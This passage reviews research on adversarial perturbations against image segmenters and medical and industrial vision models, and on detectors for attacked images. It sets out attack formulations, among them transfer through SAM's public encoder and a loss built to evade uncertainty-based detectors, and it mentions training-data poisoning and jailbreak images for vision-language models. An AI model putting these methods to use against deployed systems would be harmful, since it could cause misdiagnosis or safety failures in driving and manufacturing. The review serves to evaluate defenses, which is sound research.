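Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, also use context to explain why a perturbation can fail on another model. A segmenter labels a pixel partly from its surroundings, so a bicycle helps it recognise the rider. If a perturbation spoils the rider's features but not the bicycle's, the network may still label the rider correctly. Networks also draw on context over different distances and attend to different parts of an object, so a perturbation tuned to how one network combines regions can fail on another.

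SegTrans takes the context away while it computes the perturbation. At each step it makes five masked copies of the attacked image. Each copy is divided into 16 cells, and SegTrans keeps a square of 32 by 32 pixels in each cell and blacks out the rest. It then raises the total

Σ_j CE(f((x + δ) ⊙ m_j), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy, f the surrogate, δ the perturbation, m_j the j-th mask and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. Every visible square has to produce errors without help from its neighbours.

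The SegTrans abstract reports an average gain of 8.55% in transfer success over the state of the art. "Success" here means the mIoU points a model loses, and the gain is over a single rival, EBAD, which attacks several surrogates at once. Compared with the best of the eight older attacks in each of the 12 test settings, SegTrans leads by about 7 points on average, but by only 0.4 in one Cityscapes setting. In a test on everyday photographs, SegTrans usually lowered mIoU by more than 50 points, while random noise lowered it by 2.5, so the attack does transfer.

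Part of SegTrans's lead may come from larger perturbations. All the attacks had the same budget of 8/255, but they used different amounts of it. Song and colleagues measured image quality by PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change. Their PSNR figures convert to a typical change per value of about 7.5 brightness levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for EBAD. They describe this as a good balance between strength and stealth. Comparing the attacks at equal average perturbation size would show how much the masks contribute.

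The full results cover four segmenter designs with three encoders each, all with a clean mIoU between 56% and 64% on Cityscapes. When the surrogate and the target had the same type of encoder but different segmentation layers on top, the target's mIoU fell to 1.1% on average and was never above 2.4%. With the same design but different encoders, it averaged 12.3% and reached up to 23.3%. The 2021 results in the table above show the same pattern, since a perturbation made on PSPNet without dynamic scaling did much more damage to DeepLabV3 with the same type of encoder than to PSPNet with a deeper one. Encoders of the same type also often start from the same ImageNet weights, so they may have more in common than their design.

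Adversarial patches transfer much less well than these full-image perturbations. The patches that Shekhar and colleagues made did not transfer even between PIDNet-S, PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L, three sizes of one real-time segmentation model. The patch for PIDNet-L lowered that model's mIoU from 0.900 to 0.791, but it lowered the other two models' mIoU by less than 0.002 compared with a patch of random noise.

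Several features of the experiment may explain this. A patch controls only 2% of the image, and on convolutional networks it mostly changed labels near itself, though on the transformer SegFormer the damage spread to distant parts of the scene. Shekhar and colleagues also rescaled the street images during training but pasted the patch in afterwards at a fixed size, so the patch, unlike a perturbation trained with dynamic scaling, never had to work at several scales. They trained each patch against a single model, and name patches that work on several models as their next goal. Their result is good evidence that ordinary patches don't transfer, but it doesn't show whether patches designed to transfer would.

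### When the images or the model come from another field

A "cross-domain" attack can mean that the attacker used images from another field or a model from another field. An attacker who has the target model but lacks images from its field is in a much better position than one who lacks both.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) show both kinds in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a *generator*, a network that takes in an image and returns an altered version within the budget. After training, it can alter any new image in a single pass, without gradients. The perturbation may differ from image to image, so the trained generator is what transfers, not a fixed pattern.

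The generator learns by fooling a fixed classifier. Its loss compares the classifier's scores D for the altered image x′ with those for the clean image x:

CE(D(x′) − D(x), y),

where y is the true class. The loss is high when the alteration lowers the true class relative to the others, and it takes into account how confident the classifier was to begin with. With a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, this loss raised the *fooling rate*, the share of images whose predicted label changes, from 79% to 87% on the ImageNet classifier VGG-16.

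According to the abstract, generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. In the experiments with such high rates, the generator was trained on paintings or comics but against an ImageNet classifier, so only the images came from another field. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% of photographs and its close relative VGG-19 on 99.0%, but ResNet-152 on only 47.9%.

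In a harder test, Naseer and colleagues trained generators against a medical surrogate, ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and tested them on three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives fooling rates in per cent at a perturbation limit of 10/255.

| Source of the perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| ChexNet and chest X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
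| ChexNet and paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| ChexNet and comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |

A generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet, a medical model, beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by less than 4 on the other two classifiers. Training on paintings or comics worked better than training on X-rays, perhaps because they look more like the photographs under attack. DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three classifiers to fool, even though ChexNet has the same architecture.

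The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of about 88% for the chest X-ray generator. That figure is for VGG-19 with a budget of 32/255, at which plain noise already changes 61% of the labels. The experiment shows some transfer from a medical model to everyday photographs, but most of it is weak at the usual budgets. An attack on a hospital's model would also require transfer in the opposite direction, and the experiment involves only classifiers.

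Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, fine-tuned three classifiers from ImageNet weights, one each for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. To attack each one, they computed a single universal perturbation from 100,000 everyday photographs and added it to medical test images.

For skin images and X-rays, the perturbation was limited to 4% of the average size of an image, with size measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values. For an image with a typical pixel value of 130, this is a typical change of about 5 brightness levels. For retinal scans, the limit was 8% of the largest pixel value, which allows a pixel to change by up to about 20 levels in an image that includes white.

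On Inception V3 models, the perturbations made from photographs changed about 80% of the predictions on skin images, 50% on X-rays and 40% to 60% on retinal scans. When the attack aimed for a particular diagnosis, these perturbations often worked as well as those made from medical images. The table shows the percentage of test images that received the chosen diagnosis.

| Chosen diagnosis | Made from medical images | Made from ImageNet | Random perturbation |
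|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 97.1 | 97.1 | 14.5 |
| Abnormal blood vessels under the retina | 99.3 | 99.2 | 26.5 |
| No pneumonia | 99.3 | 97.6 | 55.7 |
| Pneumonia | 97.8 | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The random column is far from zero because some images already belong to the chosen class. The figure for pneumonia is low because the X-ray classifier labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia before any attack, so the algorithm hardly updated the perturbation. The same imbalance explains why the untargeted X-ray attack stopped at 50%. It pushed nearly every image towards "no pneumonia", which is the worse error for patients, and half of the test images were already normal. Some attacks failed outright on other architectures, and on VGG16 the melanoma perturbation from ImageNet reached only 10.5%, compared with 8.8% for a random one.

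Minagi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning from ImageNet weights creates a security vulnerability. To test this, they also trained Inception V3 from scratch on each medical dataset and attacked it with twice the earlier budgets. Perturbations from ImageNet photographs still changed 50.0% of the skin predictions, 75.3% of the retinal ones and 22.2% of the X-ray ones, compared with 7.3%, 9.9% and 0.4% for random perturbations. Perturbations from medical images changed more of the skin and X-ray predictions (92.7% and 45.9%), but not more of the retinal ones (74.5%).

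Pretraining therefore can't be the whole explanation. Every one of these attacks computed the gradients of the medical model itself, using photographs only as inputs. The results show that keeping patients' scans secret offers little protection once an attacker has the model's weights. Street photographs might well work as inputs too, but the results don't show that a perturbation computed on a model trained on street scenes or other photographs fools a medical model.

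### Through a shared encoder

The strongest evidence for transfer across fields comes from models built on the same public encoder. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) has an image encoder that turns a picture into features, a small encoder for the user's prompts, and a small decoder that turns the features into a mask. To adapt SAM to segment organs in CT scans, engineers usually keep most of the image encoder, adjust it with LoRA or *adapters* (small trainable layers inserted between existing ones), and train a new decoder.

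Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, exploited this. Their attacker has the public SAM and the image to be attacked, but not the adapted model, its training data or even a description of its task. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker passes the clean CT image x through the public encoder f and stores its features, f(x).
2. Starting from a small perturbation δ, the attacker follows the gradient of the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), so that each step moves the features farther from their clean values. This needs no labels and no decoder.
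3. The attacker feeds the altered image to the adapted model. Its encoder is still mostly SAM's, so its features move too.
4. The decoder has learned to draw organs from features of clean scans. It now receives features unlike any in its training set and draws the wrong regions.

Step 3 depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the encoder. A small perturbation δ shifts the public encoder's features by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's matrix of gradients. It shifts the adapted encoder's features by about (J + ΔJ)δ, where ΔJ is the change from fine-tuning. If ΔJ is small in the direction of δ, the two shifts are nearly the same.

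Small changes in the individual layers can still add up, because J is a product of one matrix per layer. In an encoder with 12 layers, a change of 5% in each layer amounts to 1.05¹², or an 80% change in the product, if all the changes point the same way. Xia and colleagues therefore use a *gradient-robust loss* that imitates unknown fine-tuning. If d_i is the shift in the output of layer i out of m, they maximise

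‖d_m + (1/(m − 1)) Σ r_i d_i‖,

where the sum runs over the earlier layers and the r_i are random numbers. The perturbation then relies less on the exact path from the image to the final features.

Their full attack, UMI-GRAT, also starts from a universal perturbation they computed in advance on 20,000 everyday photographs. They tested it on three kinds of adapted model, with a budget of 10/255 and 10 steps of size 2/255. The CT model segments organs in a set of 3,779 images labelled with 13 kinds of organ. The other two find shadows and camouflaged objects in photographs. MI-FGSM, the basic attack in the comparison, is iterative FGSM that averages gradients over successive steps.

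| Attack through public SAM | CT organs: Dice | Shadows: error rate, % | Camouflaged objects (COD10K): structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 1.4 | 0.883 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.8 | 4.3 | 0.372 |
| Best earlier attack | 25.7 | 5.2 | 0.366 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.2 | 12.5 | 0.360 |

Lower Dice and structure scores and a higher error rate mean more damage. All the attacks did about equally well on camouflaged objects, and one of the earlier attacks beat UMI-GRAT on CAMO, another set of such images. This fits the explanation, because these are ordinary photographs and the task resembles SAM's own. On CT and shadows, the basic attack moved the public encoder's features a long way but the adapted encoder's much less. The gradient-robust loss made a large difference there.

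Little of the attack's damage on CT came from its ready-made pattern, the universal starting perturbation. Adding only this perturbation to MI-FGSM lowered Dice from 40.8 to 37.5, while adding only the gradient-robust loss lowered it to 6.3. The attack exploited a weakness in the shared encoder, but the attacker had to compute a new perturbation from each CT image, which took about a third of a second on one graphics card.

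The study lacks a random-noise control, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall of 77 Dice points, since it did little harm to the networks that Malik and colleagues tested. The CT images come from the same challenge as Malik and colleagues' BTCV scans, on which PGD with full access to the models reduced six networks trained from scratch to an average Dice of 36. The attack through SAM reduced Dice to 5 without access to the adapted weights. The budgets, networks and scoring differ, so the gap is weak evidence about which model is more fragile, but keeping the adapted weights secret gives little protection when most of the encoder is public.

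SAM comes in three sizes, and an attack also works better when it is computed on the same size as the target. On everyday photographs, MI-FGSM computed on the smallest version reduced mIoU to 5% on that version, 24% on the middle one and 35% on the largest. UMI-GRAT narrowed these gaps when computed on the smallest version, but did slightly worse than MI-FGSM when computed on the middle one.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied the effect of pretraining more directly. They used classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, diseases in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. For each task, they made perturbations on one classifier (the surrogate) and tested them on another (the target). They compared pairs in which both classifiers started from ImageNet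 weights with pairs in which both started from random weights. They chose the perturbation strength that gave the most transfer for the least visible change.

Pretraining can reportedly increase transfer greatly, even between different architectures. The more pretraining improved a model's accuracy, the more it increased transfer. Transfer fell considerably when the surrogate and target were trained on different data, and fell further when their architectures also differed.

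One explanation is that pretrained models keep features from ImageNet and therefore share the same weaknesses. Another is that where pretraining improves accuracy most, both models may have learned the task better and become more alike as a result. Under either explanation, a hospital is more exposed if it fine-tunes a standard network on a public dataset. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on standard components and not to publish their design specifications.

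### When the models share little or nothing

None of the experiments above applies a perturbation computed on a Cityscapes segmenter to a medical scan or a photograph of a manufactured part, so related results can only suggest what would happen.

An attacker could use a driving segmenter as the surrogate and one of Malik and colleagues' organ segmenters as the target. The two networks share no weights or training images, because the organ segmenter started from random weights and learned from CT volumes. Their inputs also differ, since the street perturbation is a flat image with three colour channels, while the organ segmenter reads cubes of 96 voxels a side with one value per voxel. The attacker would have to merge the colours, resize the pattern and decide whether to repeat it through the slices. The dynamic-scaling experiments show that resizing alone can ruin a perturbation even on the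 network it was made for.

Malik and colleagues found that CosPGD perturbations can transfer poorly even between two organ segmenters trained from scratch on the same scans, and a perturbation from a street model would probably do no better. That prediction calls for some caution, because scans that the frequency attack VAFA altered to fool UNet also fooled the other networks. Smooth changes in brightness may disturb many networks in similar ways, whatever their training, and an attack on a street model might produce such a pattern by accident. If so, a smooth random pattern of the same size might do the same damage, so the fair control would be that pattern rather than pixel noise.

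It is less clear whether a perturbation would transfer between a driving segmenter and a medical classifier that both started from ImageNet weights, because they have since been trained on very different images. SAM's adapted versions stay close to the original because engineers train only small additions to its encoder, whereas full fine-tuning can change every layer. The ChexNet perturbations barely beat noise on two of three ImageNet classifiers, which gives little reason to expect strong transfer. The results from Bortsova and colleagues don't settle the question, because their surrogate and target always had the same diagnostic task.

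Many industrial detectors are closer to the SAM case than most medical networks are. PatchCore and the newer detectors built on DINOv2 leave a public encoder unchanged, so ΔJ is zero and only the memory bank and the threshold are private. An attacker with the same encoder could push the features of a good part away from their clean values, which would probably move them away from the bank and cause a false alarm. Hiding a defect would be harder because the features have to move towards bank entries that the attacker can't see, but a photograph of a good part of the same product could provide a substitute target. A driving segmenter wouldn't help with either attack, since the attacker could download the detector's own encoder.

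## Detectors built for driving and how far they carry over

Engineers who can't make a segmenter robust may still be able to detect attacked images and hand control to a person or a backup system. A detector scores each image and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One design for street scenes measures how uncertain the segmenter is, while another retrains the segmenter so that its outputs can contradict each other.

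### Measuring the segmenter's uncertainty

Maag and colleagues use only the class probabilities that the segmenter already computes. For each pixel they calculate three measures:

entropy: E = −(1/log C) Σ p_c log p_c

variation ratio: V = 1 − p_first

margin: M = p_first − p_second

Here C is the number of classes, p_c is the probability of class c, and p_first and p_second are the two largest probabilities. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With 19 classes, three example pixels would score as follows.

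| Road pixel | Probabilities | E | V | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | road 0.98, pavement 0.01, car 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Right but unsure | road 0.50, pavement 0.30, car 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Wrong and confident | car 0.98, road 0.01, pavement 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

They average each measure over the image and include the average probability of each class, which gives the 22 numbers mentioned earlier. A classifier then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the image is clean.

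Maag and colleagues compared several classifiers. The simplest is a threshold on the average entropy. Two others learn the normal range of the 22 numbers from clean images alone. A logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the 22 numbers, learns from clean images and from images altered by a targeted FGSM attack of strength 2/255. The team also trained a small convolutional network on the full entropy map instead of the averages.

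The method's weak point, as the example pixels show, is that a confidently wrong pixel gets the same three measures as a confidently right one, so only the class averages can reveal the error. The untargeted iterative attack that largely escaped detection on DeepLabv3+ makes the segmenter look more certain than usual. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) found that this attack leaves uncertainty only along the borders between regions, so average uncertainty falls below that of a clean image. A logistic regression trained on an attack that raises uncertainty would probably rate such an image as especially clean. Methods that learn the normal range can react to a shift in either direction, which may be why they did better on DDRNet.

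The 89.36% average is an "optimal" accuracy, meaning the best threshold was picked afterwards for each case. If half of the test images are attacked, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 50% of the time, so even a poor detector can hardly score below 50% at its best threshold.

Maag and Fischer also trained a detector on the outputs of DeepLabv3+ and used it to find adversarial patches in images given to DDRNet, then did the same from HRNet to BiSeNet. Detection worked better on BiSeNet, where the patch caused errors in about 36 percentage points more pixels. This tests whether detectors transfer between models, but it is an easy test because all four networks label the same street scenes with the same classes, and the two networks in each pair had similar accuracy.

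### Outputs that can contradict each other

An ordinary segmentation model ends with a softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to 1 even when the evidence behind them is inconsistent. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) removed the softmax so that inconsistencies would remain visible.

HadamardNet, published in June 2026, gives each class a *codeword*, a string of zeros and ones. The codeword's length must be a power of two and at least the number of classes, so 19 street classes need at least 32 bits. The codewords come from a Hadamard matrix, so any two differ in exactly half their bits. The network computes each bit separately, as a number between 0 and 1.

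Four bits are enough for four classes. For example, road could be 1111, car 1010, person 1100 and sky 1001. The second bit then separates road and person from car and sky. If a pixel has a 70% probability of being road and a 30% probability of being car, the four outputs should be 1, 0.7, 1 and 0.7.

Suppose an attack changes them to 1, 0.1, 1 and 0.9. The third bit now means that the pixel is certainly road or car. Given that, the second bit makes car 90% likely and the fourth makes road 90% likely, so no set of class probabilities fits all four outputs.

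To decode them, HadamardNet first computes a raw value for each class:

P_raw = (1/L) Σ b_k (2h_k − 1),

where h_k is the network's output for bit k, and b_k is +1 if the codeword has a one there and −1 if it has a zero. It then finds the nearest list of numbers that are not negative and add up to 1. To do this it subtracts the same amount from every raw value, here 0.13, and replaces any negative result with zero.

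| Class | Codeword | Raw value | Valid probability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1111 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Car | 1010 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Person | 1100 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Sky | 1001 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.13 |

The corrections have a total size of 0.8, whereas the consistent outputs would have needed none. Görnhardt and colleagues use this leftover error as the detection signal and turn it into a score for the image in three ways.

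The *error score* is the average correction over all pixels. It tends to raise false alarms on clean images with many uncertain pixels, because those pixels need larger corrections. The *regression score* allows for this by using a small network, trained on clean images, to predict the size of a pixel's correction from its entropy and highest probability. The score measures how much the actual corrections differ from the predictions. For the *quantile score*, the small network predicts the value that 85% of corrections at a given level of confidence should stay below, and the score is the share of pixels whose corrections exceed it.

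In an ablation with DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, entropy from an ordinary model gave an AUROC of 72.5%. Removing the softmax constraint, which lets the class probabilities be inconsistent, and using the error score raised it to 76.9%. Adding the codewords raised it further to 80.4%. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from removing the softmax constraint, which is simpler than introducing a code.

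The uncertainty detector can be added to a trained segmenter, but HadamardNet requires retraining it. HadamardNet did not reduce accuracy on Cityscapes, but on BDD100K, another set of driving images, mIoU was about two points lower than with ordinary outputs.

### Both detectors on the same street scenes

Görnhardt and colleagues compared the detectors on Cityscapes with the small transformer SegFormer-B0. One of the detectors was *feature squeezing*, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018. It runs the model on the original image and on copies with smoothed or more coarsely rounded pixel values, then flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The idea is that smoothing disturbs an adversarial perturbation more than it disturbs the scene.

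Each perturbation came in five strengths, from 1/255 to 16/255, measured as the typical change per colour value. The table gives AUROC in per cent over all five strengths. "Class deletion" is the attack by Metzen and colleagues, used here to remove cars.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Class deletion | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 97.1 | 98.2 | 78.0 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 80.7 |
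| HadamardNet, quantile score | 95.9 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| Entropy | 95.7 | 92.2 | 45.0 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 71.6 |

The detector by Maag and colleagues scored 74.8% overall, between the scores of entropy and HadamardNet. The difference between feature squeezing and HadamardNet is within the margin of error, but feature squeezing needs three runs of the segmenter and about three times the computation.

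The overall figures look much worse than the uncertainty detector's reported 89.36% accuracy, partly because they pool all perturbations and strengths. A detector does well on the pooled set only if one threshold works for every case.

The noise results also lower the overall figures, which are averages of the five columns. HadamardNet's AUROC for Gaussian noise of up to 2/255 is close to chance, but this noise hardly affects segmentation, so missing it is hardly a defect in an attack detector. Leaving out both kinds of noise gives averages of 91% for feature squeezing, 89% for HadamardNet and 78% for entropy.

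Entropy's 45.0% on class deletion is below chance, so predictions looked slightly more certain on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Maag and Fischer's detector did much better against a similar attack that deleted pedestrians, reaching an optimal accuracy of 96.89% on DeepLabv3+, but they allowed changes of about 25/255, which is more than any strength in the newer comparison. HadamardNet's AUROC on class deletion rose from 61.3% at 1/255 to 91.9% at 16/255, so attack strength could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

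A stronger attack isn't always easier to detect. HadamardNet's AUROC for detecting PGD attacks rose to 99.9% at 4/255, then fell to 91.9% at 16/255, even though the attack cut the segmenter's mIoU to under 3% of its clean value. Very strong attacks may push all the bits firmly towards one wrong class, which would remove the contradictions.

### The best score changes with the task and the data

Görnhardt and colleagues also used HadamardNet for *object detection*, in which a model draws boxes around objects and labels them. They trained a separate model for each row of the table, which shows AUROC over all perturbations for the three scores.

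| Task and dataset | Model | Error | Regression | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | SegFormer-B0 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | DeepLabv3+ | 80.4 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Segmentation, BDD100K | DeepLabv3+ | 70.9 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Object detection, PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 63.3 | 74.4 | 54.3 |
| Object detection, BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 63.2 | 65.0 | 57.5 |

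The quantile score is the best of the three for SegFormer-B0 and the worst for object detection. It is a share of the pixels or objects in an image, so it is precise for a Cityscapes image with about two million pixels but can take only six values for an image with five objects. The PASCAL VOC result is also unstable. It has a margin of error of 17 points, and a second comparison in the same paper reports 39.2% for what should be the same model and data.

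HadamardNet needs no attacked images for training, which is an advantage over the logistic regression. But a hospital or factory would still need attacked examples of its own images to choose among HadamardNet's three scores, because no one could have predicted from the clean images that the quantile score would fail on objects.

The error score for DeepLabv3+ was almost ten points lower on BDD100K than on Cityscapes, although the two datasets have the same kind of scenes and the same number of classes. The drop looks larger when measured by the share of perturbed images the detector catches at a 5% false-alarm rate on clean images. The figures below are for SegFormer-B0, with the quantile score on Cityscapes and the error score on BDD100K.

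| Perturbation | Caught on Cityscapes | Caught on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| PGD | 82.5% | 47.0% |
| Class deletion | 31.9% | 21.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.9% | 8.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The segmenter and the detector were both retrained on BDD100K, so this experiment tests whether the method works again on new data. Using a detector built on Cityscapes on BDD100K without retraining would probably be harder, and the experiment doesn't test that.

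The method barely worked on ADE20K, a dataset of varied everyday scenes with 150 classes. The error score reached an AUROC of 56.0% and the regression score 50.1%, while using the highest class probability worked slightly better. Görnhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of classes, the segmenter's lower accuracy and the variety of the images, all of which make outputs on clean images more erratic.

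If their explanation is right, attacks might be easier to detect in organ segmentation than on ADE20K, because there are few classes and scans of one body region look alike. This fits the finding that ordinary attacks on medical classifiers can be detected from deep features, although no experiment here tests it for segmentation models.

### What fails on scans and manufactured parts

With 13 organs and the background as classes, the detector by Maag and colleagues would have 17 inputs instead of the 22 it has for street scenes. The number can also differ between photo datasets, and is 24 for PASCAL VOC. Even if the numbers matched, a classifier trained on street scenes would be no use for organs, because its weights belong to particular classes, and the weight it learned for "road" has no meaning for a liver.

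A segmenter that separates a tumour from everything else gives only five numbers: three measures of uncertainty and two class averages. Two of the five are redundant. If the larger probability is p, the other is 1 − p, so

V = 1 − p and M = p − (1 − p) = 1 − 2V.

The margin therefore adds no information beyond the variation ratio, and the two class averages always add up to 1. This leaves the classifier with three independent numbers, compared with 21 for street scenes.

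Averaging over the image causes a further problem when the target is small. In the earlier example of a CT slice, the tumour filled 0.2% of the pixels. Suppose an attack erases it from the segmentation and raises the entropy of those pixels from 0.1 to 0.6. The average entropy of the slice rises by 0.001, which normal differences between patients would easily hide. The average probability of "tumour" falls almost to zero, but it is also close to zero in every healthy patient.

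HadamardNet has a more basic difficulty with two classes. Let the codeword be 11 for tumour and 10 for background. The first bit is always 1, so the network learns to output 1 whatever the scan shows. If the second output is h, the raw values are

(1 + (2h − 1))/2 = h for tumour and (1 − (2h − 1))/2 = 1 − h for background.

The raw values are never negative and always add up to 1, so they need no correction and the leftover error is zero. A longer code doesn't help, because the values depend only on the average of the bits in which the two codewords differ, and contradictions among those bits cancel out. The alarm signal disappears unless an attack disturbs the bits that never change in training. With a longer code, a score based on the mismatch in each bit could restore the signal, but Görnhardt and colleagues measure the error by class.

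Neither method works on most industrial anomaly detectors, because they don't output class probabilities to calculate entropy from or classes to encode. An engineer could rescale the anomaly score to between 0 and 1 and calculate an entropy from that, but it would be highest for parts near the threshold, including many that nobody attacked.

Feature squeezing asks less of the model, because it needs only two outputs to compare.

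| Detector | Needs | Medical segmenter | Industrial anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | Class probabilities | Runs with a new threshold | Undefined |
| Maag and colleagues | Class probabilities and a fixed list of classes | Needs a new classifier | Undefined |
| HadamardNet | A model trained on codewords | Needs retraining, and fails with two classes | No classes to encode |
| Feature squeezing | Any output that can be compared | Runs with a new threshold | Runs with a new threshold |

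A detector that runs on medical or industrial images may not work well on them. Smoothing can remove a fine scratch or a tiny lesion, and the resulting change in output would look like a sign of attack. Görnhardt and colleagues also had to choose a new way to compare outputs for object detection, where feature squeezing scored 69.8% overall and only 34.6% on Gaussian noise.

### Industrial anomaly detectors as attack detectors

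Industrial anomaly detectors learn what is normal and flag everything else, so they might seem well suited to finding adversarial patches in other kinds of images. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025) tested this on poisoned training images for object detectors. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds a patch to training images and changes their labels so that the trained model makes a chosen mistake whenever the patch appears.

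The test set contained each photograph of 320 by 320 pixels twice, once unaltered and once with a colourful square of 25 by 25 pixels blended in at a random position. The square covered 0.6% of the image. The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. COCO and VOC2007 are collections of everyday photographs, and MilCivVeh is a small set of images of military and civilian vehicles.

| Method | COCO | VOC2007 | MilCivVeh |
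|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, CFA and EfficientAD (industrial) | about 0.5 | – | – |
| PaDiM (industrial) | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| PAD (made to locate patches) | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |

Liezenga and colleagues think the industrial methods failed because their benchmark images are so uniform. A limited memory bank can describe a thousand bottles in the same position, but not the variety of objects in everyday photographs. An adversarial patch then stands out no more than an ordinary object, such as a bicycle, that is missing from the bank.

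PatchCore was also at a practical disadvantage in the comparison. It ran out of memory on COCO, so Liezenga and colleagues used a random 5% of the training images and kept 1% of their features, or about one in 2,000 overall. MilCivVeh was small enough to use in full, but they stopped testing PatchCore after its poor result on COCO. That result is therefore weak evidence of how PatchCore would perform in a factory or hospital that always photographs the same thing. Every attack used a visible patch, so the test does not cover faint perturbations over the whole image.

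AutoDetect carries over to new images. It computes the average reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on COCO within a small sliding window, and the highest average becomes the image's score. To use it on MilCivVeh, Liezenga and colleagues kept the autoencoder and measured the normal range of errors on just 99 clean images of vehicles. Training a new autoencoder on vehicle images did not improve the results.

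Small changes to the patch affected detection far more than the change from everyday photographs to military vehicles. The detector's window was 25 pixels wide, the same as the original patch. On COCO, AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.802 when the patch was 20 pixels wide and to 0.527 when it was 15. A picture of a banana with a white border was also harder to detect than the colourful square. An attacker who knew the window size could choose a smaller patch, although it might also do less harm.

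### Generalising to new attacks

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from the image alone, without using the attacked model, and passes them to a small classifier. Nine of the numbers describe how much fine and coarse detail the image has, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

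The subtitle calls the method "highly generalizable", and the experiments support this when the type of attack changes. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on one attack and tested it on others, using FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of images that fool classifiers. Accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. On images made to get forbidden answers from vision-language models, it ranged from 86.82% to 98.20%. They did not test FeatureLens on images from a new field, such as medical scans, or on attacks against segmentation models.

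The lowest accuracy came from a classifier trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC there was 99.19%, so its scores separated clean and attacked images almost perfectly, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. A detector can therefore still rank images correctly and need its threshold recalibrated, which AUROC alone would not show.

FeatureLens would need a new reference set and a retrained classifier to work on CT, not just a new threshold. The amount of fine detail in a scan depends on the dose and on how the scanner builds the image, and organs have none of the straight vertical edges of a street. Without these changes, every scan would be far from the reference set, whether or not it had been attacked.

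Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a straight boundary in the space of the 51 numbers can separate clean and attacked images. But the proof constructs a different boundary for each pair of a clean image and its attacked copy. A working detector needs a single boundary for all images, and the evidence that one exists comes from the experiments.

A bigger gap is that the main FeatureLens experiments, like the tests of HadamardNet and the uncertainty detector, use attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. Yang and colleagues themselves mention that Carlini and Wagner bypassed several detectors in 2017 by tailoring the attack's loss to each one.

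Maag and colleagues rely on keeping the detector private. This protects the classifier's weights, but anyone with the segmenter can calculate the 22 numbers that go into it. An attacker could maximise

L(x + δ) − λ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²,

where L is the usual attack loss, φ(x) is the list of 22 numbers and λ sets how strongly to preserve them. If all 22 numbers stay close to their clean values, any reasonably smooth classifier that uses only those numbers will give nearly the same answer as before. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier it is. Erasing a few distant pedestrians would barely move the averages anyway.

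HadamardNet could be attacked in the same way. Görnhardt and colleagues point out that every decoding step is differentiable, which is useful for training. Differentiability would also let an attacker with the model's weights subtract the leftover error from the attack loss and look for a perturbation that changes the bits consistently. It is unknown how much harm such an attack could still do. On medical classifiers, attacks that kept the features in their normal range evaded leading detectors, so the results above for attackers who don't try to hide are best read as upper limits on detection performance.

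### What a 5% false-alarm rate means in use

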